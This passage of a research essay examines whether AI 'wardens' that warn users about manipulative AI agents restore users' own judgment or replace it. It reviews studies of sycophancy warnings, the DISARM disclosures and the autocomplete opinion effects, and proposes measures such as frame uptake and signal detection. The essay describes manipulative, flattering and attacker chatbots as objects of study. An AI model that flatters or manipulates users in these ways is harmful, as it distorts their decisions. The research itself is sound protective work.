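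In another simulation, the researchers used no warden and instead told the simulated users from the start to be cautious and watch for manipulation. This worked about as well as some wardens, but several others did better. Nobody monitored the conversation or commented on the options, so at least some protection is possible without an assistant's view of the decision. The instruction may work by making users suspicious of everyone, but that would be a different failure from substitution.

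The warden mixed warning with advice when it endorsed an investor's calculations and encouraged him to stick to them. It was telling him that his reasoning was correct, even though sending him back to that reasoning sounds like the opposite of substitution. Because his calculations favoured the Anchor fund, the warden was in effect recommending Anchor, having just presented itself as his protector. If he then bought Anchor, he may have trusted his own figures or the warden's approval of them.

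The warden's messages were likely to mix warning and advice, because its instructions required every warning to include a concrete action. Researchers could separate the two by giving different participants versions of the same message. One would contain only the warning about the broker. Another would add a suggestion to check the calculations again, without saying whether they are right. A third would say that the calculations are right. If only the third version protected people, they would be relying on the warden's verdict. Including participants whose calculations were wrong would be particularly useful, because the suggestion to check would give them a chance to find the error, whereas approval would reinforce it.

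### Labels that change opinions of the AI but not its influence

A low step on the ladder doesn't always protect people. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that treated whatever they had done as reasonable and justified.

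Participants were randomly assigned to four groups, which differed in the banner that stayed above the conversation. The first group saw no banner, and the second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", which describes the tactic but contains no advice on what to think about the conflict. The fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

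The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings about sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot, made it seem less objective and made people less inclined to use it again. But they did not reliably change how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. Even the effects on opinions of the chatbot were small. The shorter sycophancy warning lowered one measure of trust by 0.18 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). It lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a reduction of 0.19 to an increase of 0.03. Before the study, Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about. The interval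 includes reductions of that size, so the warning may have helped a little.

As in the DISARM study, every participant used the manipulative chatbot. Earlier experiments had found that sycophantic chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict, but this one had no comparison group that used an ordinary chatbot or no chatbot, so it can't show how much influence there was for the warnings to remove.

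Several differences might explain why DISARM worked so much better. Its labels appeared under particular replies and pointed to particular phrases, whereas the banner gave a general warning that people could easily assume applied only to others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, which the banner didn't change. DISARM's attacker also argued for something participants had doubted, so resisting meant keeping their original view. A sycophantic chatbot supports what people already want to believe about themselves, so someone who discounts its flattery still has her own reasons for thinking she was right.

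The results also show why researchers should measure an attacker's influence directly rather than infer it from trust in the attacker. DISARM reduced both, but the sycophancy warnings reduced trust with little or no effect on judgment, and the barking dog changed choices without making people report more manipulation.

### Removing the facts from an argument

Costello and colleagues tested the counterargument step by removing elements from an AI that argues against conspiracy theories. The AI faces no attacker, but its role is similar to that of a protector trying to undo a false belief. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with one of several versions of the AI.

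The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief fell by only 3.8 points when the AI was instructed not to use evidence or reasoned arguments, though it still said that the theory was false and tried to persuade people. The other changes, including shorter replies and telling the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, made no detectable difference. Belief still fell by 9.1 points when participants were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. However, each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so smaller effects may have been missed.

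The AI's opinion that the theory was false was mostly not enough to persuade people, which suggests that the content of the argument matters more than the fact that an AI is making it. The AI without facts also told more stories and appealed more to empathy, so the two versions differed in style as well as evidence. Shortening the replies to about half their length, which also removed a third of the factual claims, did not weaken the effect, so people were probably not just overwhelmed by the amount of information.

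People may defer to an AI even when it gives them evidence. Few can check a detailed claim about a historical event during a short conversation, so they may accept the AI's facts as readily as others would accept its conclusion. Some of the data fit this. When Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with two earlier ones, the AI lowered belief more among people who generally trusted AI, by about 2 extra points for each step on a 7-point scale of trust. But it still lowered belief by almost 11 points among people whose trust was well below average, so trust seems to strengthen the effect but not to be necessary for it.

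It therefore matters whether users can check the facts a protector cites. In the fund example, they have a fact sheet in front of them. A researcher could have the assistant quote it correctly to some users and misquote one of X's fees to others. Those who check the assistant's reasons would notice the error, while those who take its facts on trust would repeat it when someone later asks why they rejected X.

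## Measuring whose framing users repeat

A user who rejects fund X can usually say why, and her answer may show where her reasons came from. If she mentions fees, and only the assistant had brought them up, she may have adopted its way of looking at the decision along with its advice. Communication researchers would say she repeated the assistant's *frame*, the consideration (such as cost, safety or fairness) through which it presented the choice.

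Users may not know whether a reason is their own. Researchers have a record of what everyone said, so they can compare a user's explanation with what the user wrote beforehand and with what the attacker and the assistant said.

### Collecting and coding users' reasons

Before the conversation, each user reads the fact sheet and writes down what matters to her in choosing a fund. After the conversation, she chooses a fund and explains why in an empty text box. The box has to come before any question that mentions fees or risk, since such a question could give her a reason she didn't have. Asking what matters to her beforehand may also affect her later answers. Researchers can check this by leaving that question out for a random half of the users.

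The researchers then list the frames that the attacker and the assistant used, with a definition and some borderline examples for each. Coders split every explanation into separate reasons and give each reason a frame. They should not know which group a user was in, because a coder who expects the assistant to be influential may see influence that isn't there. Coders who read the whole conversation will soon work out the group, so it is safer to show them only the explanations, in random order and without phrases such as "as the assistant told me". The researchers can then use the records to match each frame to the attacker, the assistant, the user's earlier reasons or none of these.

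The table shows the codes for an explanation given by an invented user who bought fund Y. She had written beforehand that she might need her money soon. The attacker had stressed last year's returns, and the assistant had stressed fees.

| Reason she gives | Frame | Source | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Y costs less every year." | Fees | Assistant | Accepts |
| "One good year for X proves nothing." | Recent returns | Attacker | Rejects |
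| "I can take my money out early." | Access to savings | Her earlier reasons | Accepts |
| "My sister has had it for years." | Other people's experience | None of these | Accepts |

The last column is essential because a simple count would record her second reason as a success for the attacker, even though she uses the attacker's frame only to reject it. An assistant that explains what is wrong with the attacker's argument will probably make such rejections more common, so a simple count would give a more effective assistant a worse score.

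Some reasons have more than one possible source. If a user listed fees as a reason before the assistant mentioned them, the reason should count as hers. If instead the attacker and the assistant both raised fees, coders cannot tell which of them she got the reason from, whatever rule they use, so such reasons need a separate category.

At least two coders should label the same sample independently, and the researchers should report how well they agree. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when a frame is rare. If two coders each find the fees frame in 10 percent of explanations, they will agree about 82 percent of the time even if they label at random, mostly by both not finding it. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

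alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Chance alone would make these two coders disagree on 18 percent of explanations. If they actually disagree on 9 percent, alpha is 1 − 9/18, or 0.5, although they agree 91 percent of the time. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

### Why overlap overstates influence

Suppose 48 percent of users mention fees after talking to an assistant that argued from fees. The assistant may not have given all of them that reason, because fees are on the fact sheet and obvious to consider, so some users would have mentioned them anyway. Comparing their answers with the reasons they wrote beforehand only partly solves the problem, since few people list everything they care about at the first attempt.

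The solution is to vary the assistant's frame at random. One group's assistant argues from frame *f* and another group's argues from frame *g*, and both recommend the same fund. *Frame uptake* is the difference in how often users mention *f*:

frame uptake = P(mention *f* when the assistant used *f*) − P(mention *f* when it used *g*)

In an invented example, *f* is fees and *g* is worst-case loss, the amount a fund could lose in a bad year. Fund Y has lower fees and a smaller worst-case loss than Fund X, so the assistant can truthfully recommend Y to both groups. Fees are mentioned by 48 percent of users whose assistant argued from fees and 20 percent of those whose assistant argued from worst-case loss. Frame uptake is the difference, 28 points, so at least 28 in 100 users would mention fees if the assistant argued from fees but not if it argued from worst-case loss. Using the 48 percent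 alone would overstate this minimum by 20 points.

Both assistants have to make the same recommendation because people choose reasons to fit their choices. If the assistant that talked about fees recommended Y while the other recommended Z, more of the first assistant's users would buy Y, and they would then mention whatever is good about Y, including its fees.

Changing a frame without also changing the strength of the recommendation can be hard. The University of Chicago describes an experiment in which people read the résumés of two closely matched candidates for a job as a financial analyst, then wrote evaluations from memory. As they wrote, an autocomplete tool suggested phrases about one candidate, Jennifer. Some people were offered phrases about her competence, such as "analytical and logical approach", and others were offered phrases about her warmth, such as "warm and friendly".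 This is close to the design needed to measure frame uptake, because the candidate stays the same while the frame varies. But for a job in finance, praising her analytical skill also supports her more strongly than praising her friendliness. A pilot study should therefore check that people find the two arguments for fund Y about equally persuasive.

The loss argument may also have lowered the second group's figure to 20 percent by drawing people's attention away from fees. A third group, whose assistant recommends Y without giving a reason, would show whether it did. If 26 percent of that group mentioned fees, the fees argument would have added 22 percentage points and the loss argument would have removed 6.

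The third group also helps interpret users' choices. Suppose 60 percent of users buy Y in all three groups, twice as many as would buy it without the assistant. The assistant's reasons then changed how people explained their choice but not what they bought, which would suggest that they followed the recommendation and afterwards justified it with whatever reason they had heard. If Y sold much better with a reason than without one, the reasons would account for at least some of the persuasion.

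Researchers should compare users by the frame the assistant was assigned, even if it strayed from its instructions. A user who cares about fees will ask about them, and an assistant that was supposed to discuss only losses may well answer. If the researchers then moved her into the fees group, they would count her existing interest in fees as the assistant's influence.

The same formula measures the attacker's influence if the researchers vary the attacker's frame but keep its goal the same. An assistant that restores judgment should reduce users' uptake of the attacker's frames, not counting cases where users mention a frame to reject it, without causing much uptake of its own frames.

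### Competing frames in politics

The method comes from research on political news. In one experiment on media coverage of gay rights, people who had seen the issue framed around either equality or morality were particularly likely to explain their views in the language of that frame. However, the frames also led people to use this language in ways that challenged the frames, so a count of repeated frames has to separate acceptance from rejection.

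That experiment also found that the morality frame interfered with the effect of the equality frame. The same could happen when a user hears from both an attacker and an assistant. Low uptake of the attacker's frame might therefore mean only that the assistant's frame interfered with it, not that the assistant helped the user see what was wrong with it.

Simon and Jerit (2007), in *Toward a Theory Relating Political Discourse, Media, and Public Opinion*, studied a single-word frame. In the American debate over banning a procedure that critics called "partial-birth abortion", supporters of a ban tended to say "baby" and opponents of a ban "fetus". In a case before the Supreme Court, "baby" made up 93 percent of the uses of the two words in the main brief for the ban, and 38 percent in the main brief against it.

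To see how the vocabulary spread, Simon and Jerit then measured how often Congress and the *New York Times* used "baby" relative to "fetus" in each week from 1996 to 2000. Earlier usage in Congress helped predict later usage in the newspaper's coverage, even after they controlled for the newspaper's own earlier usage. Usage in Congress depended only on its own past. A researcher could apply the same test to a conversation by checking whether the assistant's mention of fees in one turn predicts the user's mention in the next, given what the user had already said. The test shows who used a frame first, which a simple count of shared words does not. But it can't rule out a common cause, such as an attacker whose remarks about fees prompt both the assistant and the user to mention them.

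Simon and Jerit also ran an experiment on "uptake", but they measured whether an article's vocabulary changed readers' support for a ban, while here the word refers to readers adopting the vocabulary themselves. Support was higher among people whose article said only "baby" than among those whose article said only "fetus". Readers of a third article, which alternated between the two words, had views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who read only "baby", and the proportions of the two words didn't seem to matter.

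This result conflicts with a well-known theory that people's answers to survey questions reflect the balance of the messages they have heard. If the result also holds for conversations about money, users won't necessarily adopt the frame they hear most often. Researchers would then have to look at what users say, not just count how often the attacker and the assistant used each frame. But a single pair of words, on an issue where one of them carries so much emotion, is a narrow basis for a prediction about fund fees.

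### Autocomplete and the choice of topics

The closest evidence on AI comes from writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an autocomplete assistant biased for or against social media, and others wrote without AI. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph favouring the assistant's side, and significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion.

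People may have agreed with the assistant only because they had accepted its sentences. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for influence beyond the accepted text. They reanalysed 1,291 of the earlier experiment's writing sessions, 462 of them without AI. They also interviewed 19 new participants, who watched a replay of their own session and described what they had been thinking at each point.

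To trace ideas, Bhat and colleagues had a language model propose topics for a sample of sentences. They grouped its several thousand suggestions into 20 topics, such as "loneliness and isolation", partly by computer and partly by hand. Another language model then split the text into segments and assigned each one a topic. The researchers checked samples of these labels for plausibility, which is a weaker check than having people label the same segments independently.

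The topics in the essays resembled those in the suggestions. "Addiction and distraction" accounted for 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of that group's finished essays. Text that participants wrote themselves on this topic made up 7.5 percent. Across all topics, each additional suggestion a participant saw was associated with about 4.4 more words on its topic, including about 2 that the participant wrote herself.

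Bhat and colleagues also compared the odds that a participant would write about a topic with and without seeing a suggestion about it. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds were 3.97 times as high with a suggestion, and 1.65 times as high counting only text that participants wrote themselves. If 20 percent of people would write about a topic without a suggestion, a ratio of 3.97 raises this to about 50 percent, and 1.65 raises it to 29 percent.

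Part of this link may run in the opposite direction. Autocomplete continues whatever the writer has begun, so someone who starts a sentence about loneliness will see suggestions about loneliness, and would probably have kept writing about it without them. Obvious topics also tend to come up in both suggestions and essays, even if neither affects the other. Bhat and colleagues describe their work as "not strictly causal".

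The comparison between groups is more convincing, because a participant's group did not depend on what she typed. Compared with people who had no AI, those with the positive assistant devoted more of their essays to benefits such as global connections, and those with the critical assistant wrote more about harms such as bullying. But the two assistants differed in their conclusions as well as their topics. Someone persuaded by the critical assistant would naturally write about harms, even if she thought of them all herself. To measure frame uptake, researchers would need two critical assistants, for instance one that stressed addiction and one that stressed bullying.

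The topic labels also don't show whether writers agreed with the suggestions. Some people Bhat and colleagues interviewed wrote counterarguments to suggestions they disliked. One participant, who was less positive about social media than the assistant, said the suggestions were "making me want to argue against this". An essay written against the suggestions would still match their topics closely. The assistant influenced such writers by setting the topic of the argument, which is a different kind of influence from getting them to adopt its view.

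A more recent study in *Science Advances* also found that autocomplete suggestions can shift the views of people who ignore them, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, a Cornell researcher who worked on both of the earlier studies, says that few people realise this is happening. A test of influence substitution should therefore include users who rejected the assistant's advice, since they may still have used its framing to decide.

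These participants were all writing an essay with suggestions appearing at the cursor, and they had no attacker to resist. In interviews, people said the suggestions were hard to ignore and easier to evaluate than to replace with something of their own. A protector that comments only occasionally, in a separate window, would leave users more time to think. But a user who has just learned that someone is deceiving her may pay closer attention to a protector than she would to an autocomplete.

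### What DISARM's coding of user messages leaves out

The DISARM study by Smith and colleagues provides the most detailed coding so far of what people say while protected. They coded all 1,927 messages from the participants who received its disclosures, using 16 categories for how people responded to the manipulative chatbot. Three coders independently labelled 20 of the conversations and reached an alpha of 0.82. They then split most of the rest, with one coder for each conversation.

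The 16 categories form five groups:

| Type of response | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Continuing without resistance | 40.5% |
| Arguing with the content of the advice | 28.4% |
| Redirecting the chatbot or refusing a request | 24.0% |
| Expressing doubt, discomfort or anger | 7.0% |
| Challenging the chatbot's motives | 4.6% |

A few messages fall into more than one group. People disputed the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they questioned why it was making them. This is mildly reassuring about substitution, because DISARM's disclosures were mostly about the chatbot's tactics and motives. We would expect participants who were only repeating the disclosures to talk about those, and few did.

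But the coding shows how people resisted, not where their reasons came from. One participant told the chatbot, "I need objective advice, not flattery". Flattery is a tactic DISARM could name on the screen, but it is also a word anyone might use about a chatbot. The coders labelled the message as an order to stop manipulating, which is correct whether the participant spotted the flattery alone or read the word in DISARM's explanation. Similarly, 12 percent of messages objected that the advice didn't fit the participant's own situation or values. These objections sound like independent judgment, but some may have been prompted by a disclosure about the chatbot's incentives.

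Smith and colleagues did not code the conversations of participants without DISARM, which would show how often users complain about flattery, or argue back at all, without help. The conversations with DISARM are a partial substitute because it made no disclosures until the chatbot's third reply. Participants sent about eight messages each, so perhaps a third of the coded messages came before any disclosure. Comparing each person's earlier and later messages would be informative, although people may also become more critical as a conversation goes on.

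In the study, participants who more often continued without resistance moved further toward the chatbot's goal (r = 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Smith and colleagues warn against concluding from this correlation that arguing back protected people. Someone who is coming to agree with the chatbot has less reason to argue with it. Challenging the chatbot's motives had no reliable relationship with the direction in which beliefs moved, so the people who talked most like DISARM's disclosures were not clearly the best protected. However, such challenges were so rare that the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

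Smith and colleagues may already have some of the missing information. After the conversation, participants in both groups wrote whether their opinion had changed and why, but the formal analysis didn't include these answers. Coders could mark whether each reason had appeared in the chatbot's messages, DISARM's disclosures, both or neither. If people with DISARM used its terms much more often than people without it, they probably picked those terms up from the interface. The comparison couldn't show whether the terms had replaced participants' own reasons, because participants gave only ratings before the conversation.

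### Comparing texts automatically

Human coding is slow, so researchers may want a measure that works on thousands of explanations. A language model can turn a text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists gives a rough score for how much the texts have in common.

Two texts about funds will always be somewhat similar, so the score needs a comparison. For each user, the researcher can calculate:

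excess similarity = similarity to the user's own transcript − average similarity to other users' transcripts

Here a transcript contains only the assistant's messages. If a user's explanation scores 0.62 against her own transcript and an average of 0.55 against other users' transcripts, her excess similarity is 0.07. The 0.55 represents the similarity that any explanation of this topic would have to any assistant's messages about it. The other users must have discussed the same topic in the same experimental group, or the subtraction would pick up differences between topics or groups.

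This measure can overstate or understate the assistant's influence. Its most serious weakness is that it misses influence shared by all users. If the assistant gave every user the same argument about fees and they all repeated it, each explanation would match other users' transcripts as closely as the user's own. Excess similarity would be zero even though influence substitution was almost complete. Randomly varying the assistant's frame avoids this problem because the researcher can compare each explanation with transcripts from the group that heard the other frame.

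The measure can also indicate influence where there is none, because assistants repeat what users tell them. If a user says she is saving for a boat, her assistant will mention the boat, and she probably will too when she explains her choice. Her explanation then resembles her own transcript because the assistant repeated her words. An assistant that adapts its arguments to the user, like the AI in Rahman and colleagues' investment study, would score particularly high for this reason. Researchers can reduce the problem by removing from the transcript anything the user raised first, whether in the conversation or in the reasons she wrote beforehand.

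Embeddings are also poor at telling agreement from disagreement. "I chose Y because of the fees" and "I ignored what it said about fees" share a subject and may receive similar scores, so a user who argued with the assistant could look like one who followed it. The automated score is best used to supplement human coding. If the two disagree on a hand-coded sample, researchers should trust the human coders.

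### Borrowed reasons and borrowed conclusions

Even if measured well, a frame uptake of 28 points does not prove that the assistant replaced anyone's judgment, because a user who checked the fees on the fact sheet and decided they mattered would mention them too.

One way to tell the difference is to test whether the user's choice depends on the reason she gives. After a user has chosen Y and cited its fees, the researcher can ask which fund she would choose if all three had the same fees. If fees decided the matter, she should at least reconsider. A user who simply accepted the recommendation is more likely to stay with Y and find another reason for it. Some people have several good reasons for choosing Y and will sensibly stay with it, so it is better to compare groups than to judge individuals. If users who heard the fees argument are no more likely to switch than users who heard a recommendation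 without a reason, the argument probably had little effect on their choice.

The opposite mistake is to treat an original explanation as proof of an independent decision. One participant in the interviews by Bhat and colleagues accepted the assistant's general sentences about how social media connects people, then supported them with personal experiences. A coder who traced only the reasons would have missed that the assistant supplied the claims. Another participant said of the edited suggestions, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently."

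People in this position may be sure that they are thinking for themselves. One participant denied being influenced and cited having turned down some of the assistant's suggestions. But the assistant had still chosen which ideas to offer, and turning down some doesn't show that the rest had no effect.

If users rarely repeat the assistant's framing, that is weak evidence that they are judging for themselves unless the researchers also vary what the assistant recommends. If users buy whichever fund it recommends but explain the purchase in their own words, they have adopted its conclusion and supplied their own reasons. If they repeat its point about fees but often buy a different fund, they have probably treated its argument as one consideration among several, which is how people normally use advice.

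## Tests for general suspicion and lasting skill

A user who resists an attacker and explains her decision in her own words may still be unable to tell a manipulator from an honest adviser. The warning may have made her wary of both, or she may have resisted only because the assistant pointed out each trick. Researchers can't determine this from the protected conversation alone, because it includes only one adviser and the assistant is present throughout. They also need to see how users treat honest advice and what they do once the assistant is gone.

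### Discrimination and caution

*Signal detection theory* is a method for studying how well people tell two kinds of thing apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, mention lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury decisions among its uses. Here the two kinds are honest and manipulative advice. A user who accepts honest advice scores a *hit*, and one who accepts manipulative advice commits a *false alarm*. (This is the user's mistake, unlike the false alarms of a protector that warns about an honest agent.)

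The theory assumes that each piece of advice gives the user a stronger or weaker impression of honesty, and that she accepts it if the impression is strong enough. Honest advice makes a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, so users will make some mistakes wherever they set the cut-off. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F therefore depend both on how different the two kinds of advice seem to the user and on how strict she is. Two formulas separate these influences:

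discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent. d′ is 0 if users accept both kinds of advice equally often, and it rises as they get better at telling the two kinds apart. c is negative when users lean toward accepting advice and positive when they lean toward rejecting it.

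The gap between the two acceptance rates can grow even when users' judgment hasn't improved. Suppose users accept 98 percent of honest advice and 50 percent of manipulative advice, and that after a warning they accept 84 and 16 percent. The gap has grown from 48 to 68 points, but d′ is still about 2 and c has risen from about −1 to 0, so the warning has only made users stricter.

Two reanalyses disagree about whether training against misinformation improves people's judgment or only makes them more suspicious. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of two online games that teach players how misinformation works. When the true and fake items were comparable, players became no better at telling them apart and called more of both false. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis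 of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos made people better at telling true from false without making them more sceptical overall. The later analysis covers far more data, but it is too early to call the question settled.

d′ separates discrimination from caution only if users' impressions of honest and manipulative advice both follow bell curves with the same spread, and researchers can't check this from yes-or-no decisions. If users instead rate how much they trust each adviser, researchers can calculate the hit and false-alarm rates at every cut-off and plot one against the other. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Higham recommends this measure because differences in average ratings also mix discrimination with caution.

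### The warden simulations

Wachowiak and colleagues ran simulations that included both attackers and benign agents, so their results allow a rough calculation of d′ and c. Language models played the users in 14 scenarios, such as hiring, voting and granting access to files. The main analysis covered 9,408 runs in which the attacker was the most capable of three models from one family and the user was the least capable. The table shows their statistical model's estimates of the average success rates, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The last two columns follow from the formulas.

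| Condition | Benign agent succeeded | Attacker succeeded | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warden | 93.0% (88.0–96.1) | 32.2% (21.4–45.5) | 1.94 | −0.51 |
| Warden | 82.3% (68.3–91.0) | 7.4% (3.6–14.7) | 2.37 | 0.26 |

With the warden, the simulated users discriminated better and were also more cautious. The change in c somewhat overstates the harm, because c also rises when users reject more of the attacker's proposals. If the attacker's success rate had fallen to 7.4 percent while the benign agent's stayed at 93.0 percent, c would still have risen to about −0.01. The rest of the rise, about 0.27, comes from the benign agent's lost successes. Without those losses, d′ would have reached 2.92.

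The gain in discrimination is less certain than the increase in caution. In the unadjusted results, attacker success fell from 34.7 to 12.3 percent, while benign success fell by 14.8 points, a larger drop than in the table. Assuming benign success started at 90 percent, d′ would have risen only from about 1.7 to 1.8. Wachowiak and colleagues found that the warden reduced attacker success significantly more than benign success, so some gain seems likely, but its size depends on the figures used.

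Averaging over scenarios can also distort d′. Without a warden, attacker success ranged from under 10 percent to over 90, depending on the scenario and the models. *Problematic effects of aggregation in zROC analysis and a hierarchical modeling solution* (Morey, Pratte and Rouder, 2008) shows how much such variation can matter in memory research, using two hypothetical sets of items. People discriminated both sets equally well, with a d′ of 2.0, but judged them by different cut-offs. Combining the sets gave a d′ of 1.43, and a larger sample would not have corrected the error. Researchers should therefore estimate d′ for each scenario, or use a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios and between users.

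The simulated users are a poor guide to how people respond to the warden. Wachowiak and colleagues report that simulated users under attack followed the warden's advice extremely closely, and that the warden affected people and models similarly only in the investment scenario. In the human study, benign success fell by 8.6 points, much less than attacker success did, so d′ probably rose there too, but the simulations can't show by how much.

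These figures also probably do not measure the detection of manipulation. The benign agent "succeeded" when the user made the right decision, such as hiring the stronger candidate, whether or not she had listened to the agent. A user who ignored both agents, read the candidates' profiles and picked the stronger one 90 percent of the time would have a hit rate of 90 percent, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent and a d′ of 2.56 without ever considering who was honest. One scenario comes closer to testing whether users can tell the agents apart. In it, a person asks for a classified file, and the user has to check a passcode that the benign agent knows and the attacker does not.

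Even an ideal version of this experiment would measure the user and the warden together. The warden sent more than twice as many high-risk warnings about attackers as about benign agents, so a user who obeyed every such warning would appear to discriminate well. Her d′ would rise even though the warden's judgment had replaced her own, which is influence substitution. Researchers have to test the user without the warden to find out what she can do herself.

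### What users do when the assistant is gone

A test of lasting skill could remove the assistant and give users new decisions with new advisers, half of them honest and half manipulative. The comparison group would be users who had earlier faced the original attacker without help. The invented figures below show what each explanation of resistance predicts.

| Group | Accept honest advice | Accept manipulation | d′ | c |
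|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the assistant | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Judgment restored, and skill learned | 80% | 35% | 1.23 | −0.23 |
| Adopted the assistant's view | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| General distrust | 58% | 35% | 0.59 | 0.09 |

Users who have learned to recognise manipulation and users who distrust everyone both accept 35 percent of the manipulative advice, so only their response to honest advice distinguishes them. Users who adopted the assistant's view no longer have it to follow in the new conversations, so they do no better than people who never used it. They could do worse if they have lost the habit of checking advice.

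A warning can also restore someone's judgment for one conversation without teaching her anything, in which case she too would look like the comparison group. So a higher d′ is good evidence of lasting skill, but an unchanged d′ is ambiguous.

The new decisions should differ from the old one in subject, and some of the attackers should use tactics that the assistant never mentioned. Otherwise a user could pass by remembering that deadlines are suspicious. The researchers should record what users choose as well as whether they can spot a tactic. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' barking-dog study, participants were most likely to flag messages in which the chatbot claimed human feelings or memories. They flagged 14 percent of these, yet went along with the chatbot's suggestion 73.3 percent of the time. Across the study, people who were less susceptible to misinformation flagged more manipulative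 messages but did not resist them noticeably more often.

Some tools seem to leave people with a skill. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) tested several ways of showing readers that a text was biased, then had them mark biased words on their own. Readers who had seen biased words highlighted had a d′ 0.25 higher than a control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.46). None of the other indicators raised d′ significantly. Marking biased words is much easier than resisting someone who argues back, but the result is some reason to test whether pointing to a particular phrase, as DISARM did, teaches more than a general alert.

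### A month of discussing fake news with an AI

The most direct evidence on lasting skill comes from Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain for three sessions over four weeks. After 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, 67 remained. Participants saw news headlines with images and judged whether each item was real or fake. The fake items were AI-generated.

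Each session, in weeks 0, 2 and 4, had the same three phases. Participants first judged four items alone, two real and two fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web. The chatbot argued for the correct answer if a participant was wrong and reinforced their view if they were right. After up to nine exchanges about an item, participants judged it again. Finally, without help, they judged new items, four of which counted in the analysis.

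While participants had the chatbot, their accuracy rose by 22.4 percentage points in week 0, 15.3 in week 2 and 26.1 in week 4. Those who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81 percent of conversations, and those who started with the right answer kept it in 99 percent. The researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged, so agreeing with it nearly always gave the right answer.

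These gains did not carry over to new items. On the items that participants judged alone after using the chatbot, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points from each session to the next, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. In terms of signal detection theory, participants became worse at telling real news from fake and more willing to accept items as real, which is the opposite of general distrust.

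Participants' accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues take this smaller decline as a sign that people partly recovered between sessions, and that the larger decline was at least partly a short-term effect of having just used the chatbot. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so people may not have recovered at all.

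Rani and colleagues' main explanation is dependence. They suggest that participants learned to trust the chatbot to check the news and so became less vigilant themselves. A keyword count of the conversations gives this some support. Phrases agreeing with the chatbot, such as "you're right", rose from 20.9 to 28.5 percent, while phrases the researchers took as signs of independent thinking, such as "I think", stayed at about 7 percent. But people might also agree more with a chatbot because they have noticed it is usually right.

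Fatigue or boredom could also explain the decline, and Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group who did the same tasks without AI. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of how people judge AI-generated disinformation, found that correct detection of fake items fell from 71.2 to 60.9 percent under sustained exposure. Tiredness within a session would not alone make week 4 worse than week 0, since every session had the same phases, but people might put in less effort each time they return. The study by Rani and colleagues therefore shows that participants did not gain a lasting skill, but only suggests that the chatbot made them lose a skill they had.

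Participants' own accounts were an unreliable measure of learning. Rani and colleagues classed 27 percent of participants as initially sceptical but later feeling that the chatbot had taught them something, although accuracy across the sample was falling. They classed another 21 percent as becoming dependent. These categories are rather loose, since the paper quotes the same remark, "I was fairly passive in this process", as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

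Participants tended to be better at detecting fake items unaided after conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions, such as which details they could verify (r = 0.29), but slightly worse at detecting them while the chatbot was helping (r = −0.18). If this pattern holds up, a chatbot that gives people more protection during a conversation might teach them less. However, the researchers examined many such correlations, so some would look significant by chance. An experiment that randomly assigned people to a chatbot that asks guiding questions or one that gives answers would provide much stronger evidence.

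The study had no attacker, and its chatbot gave a verdict on each item, an intervention near the top of the ladder. A protector that only names tactics might teach users more. A researcher could test this by repeating the three phases with manipulative and honest advisers in place of news items, and adding a group that never has the assistant.

### Telling users that the assistant was mistaken

Two further proposed tests could show what a user's view is based on. Neither is an established method in research on AI protectors.

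In a retraction test, users choose a fund after the protected conversation, and a random half then learn that they should disregard the assistant's preference. The others read an unrelated message of the same length. Everyone chooses again:

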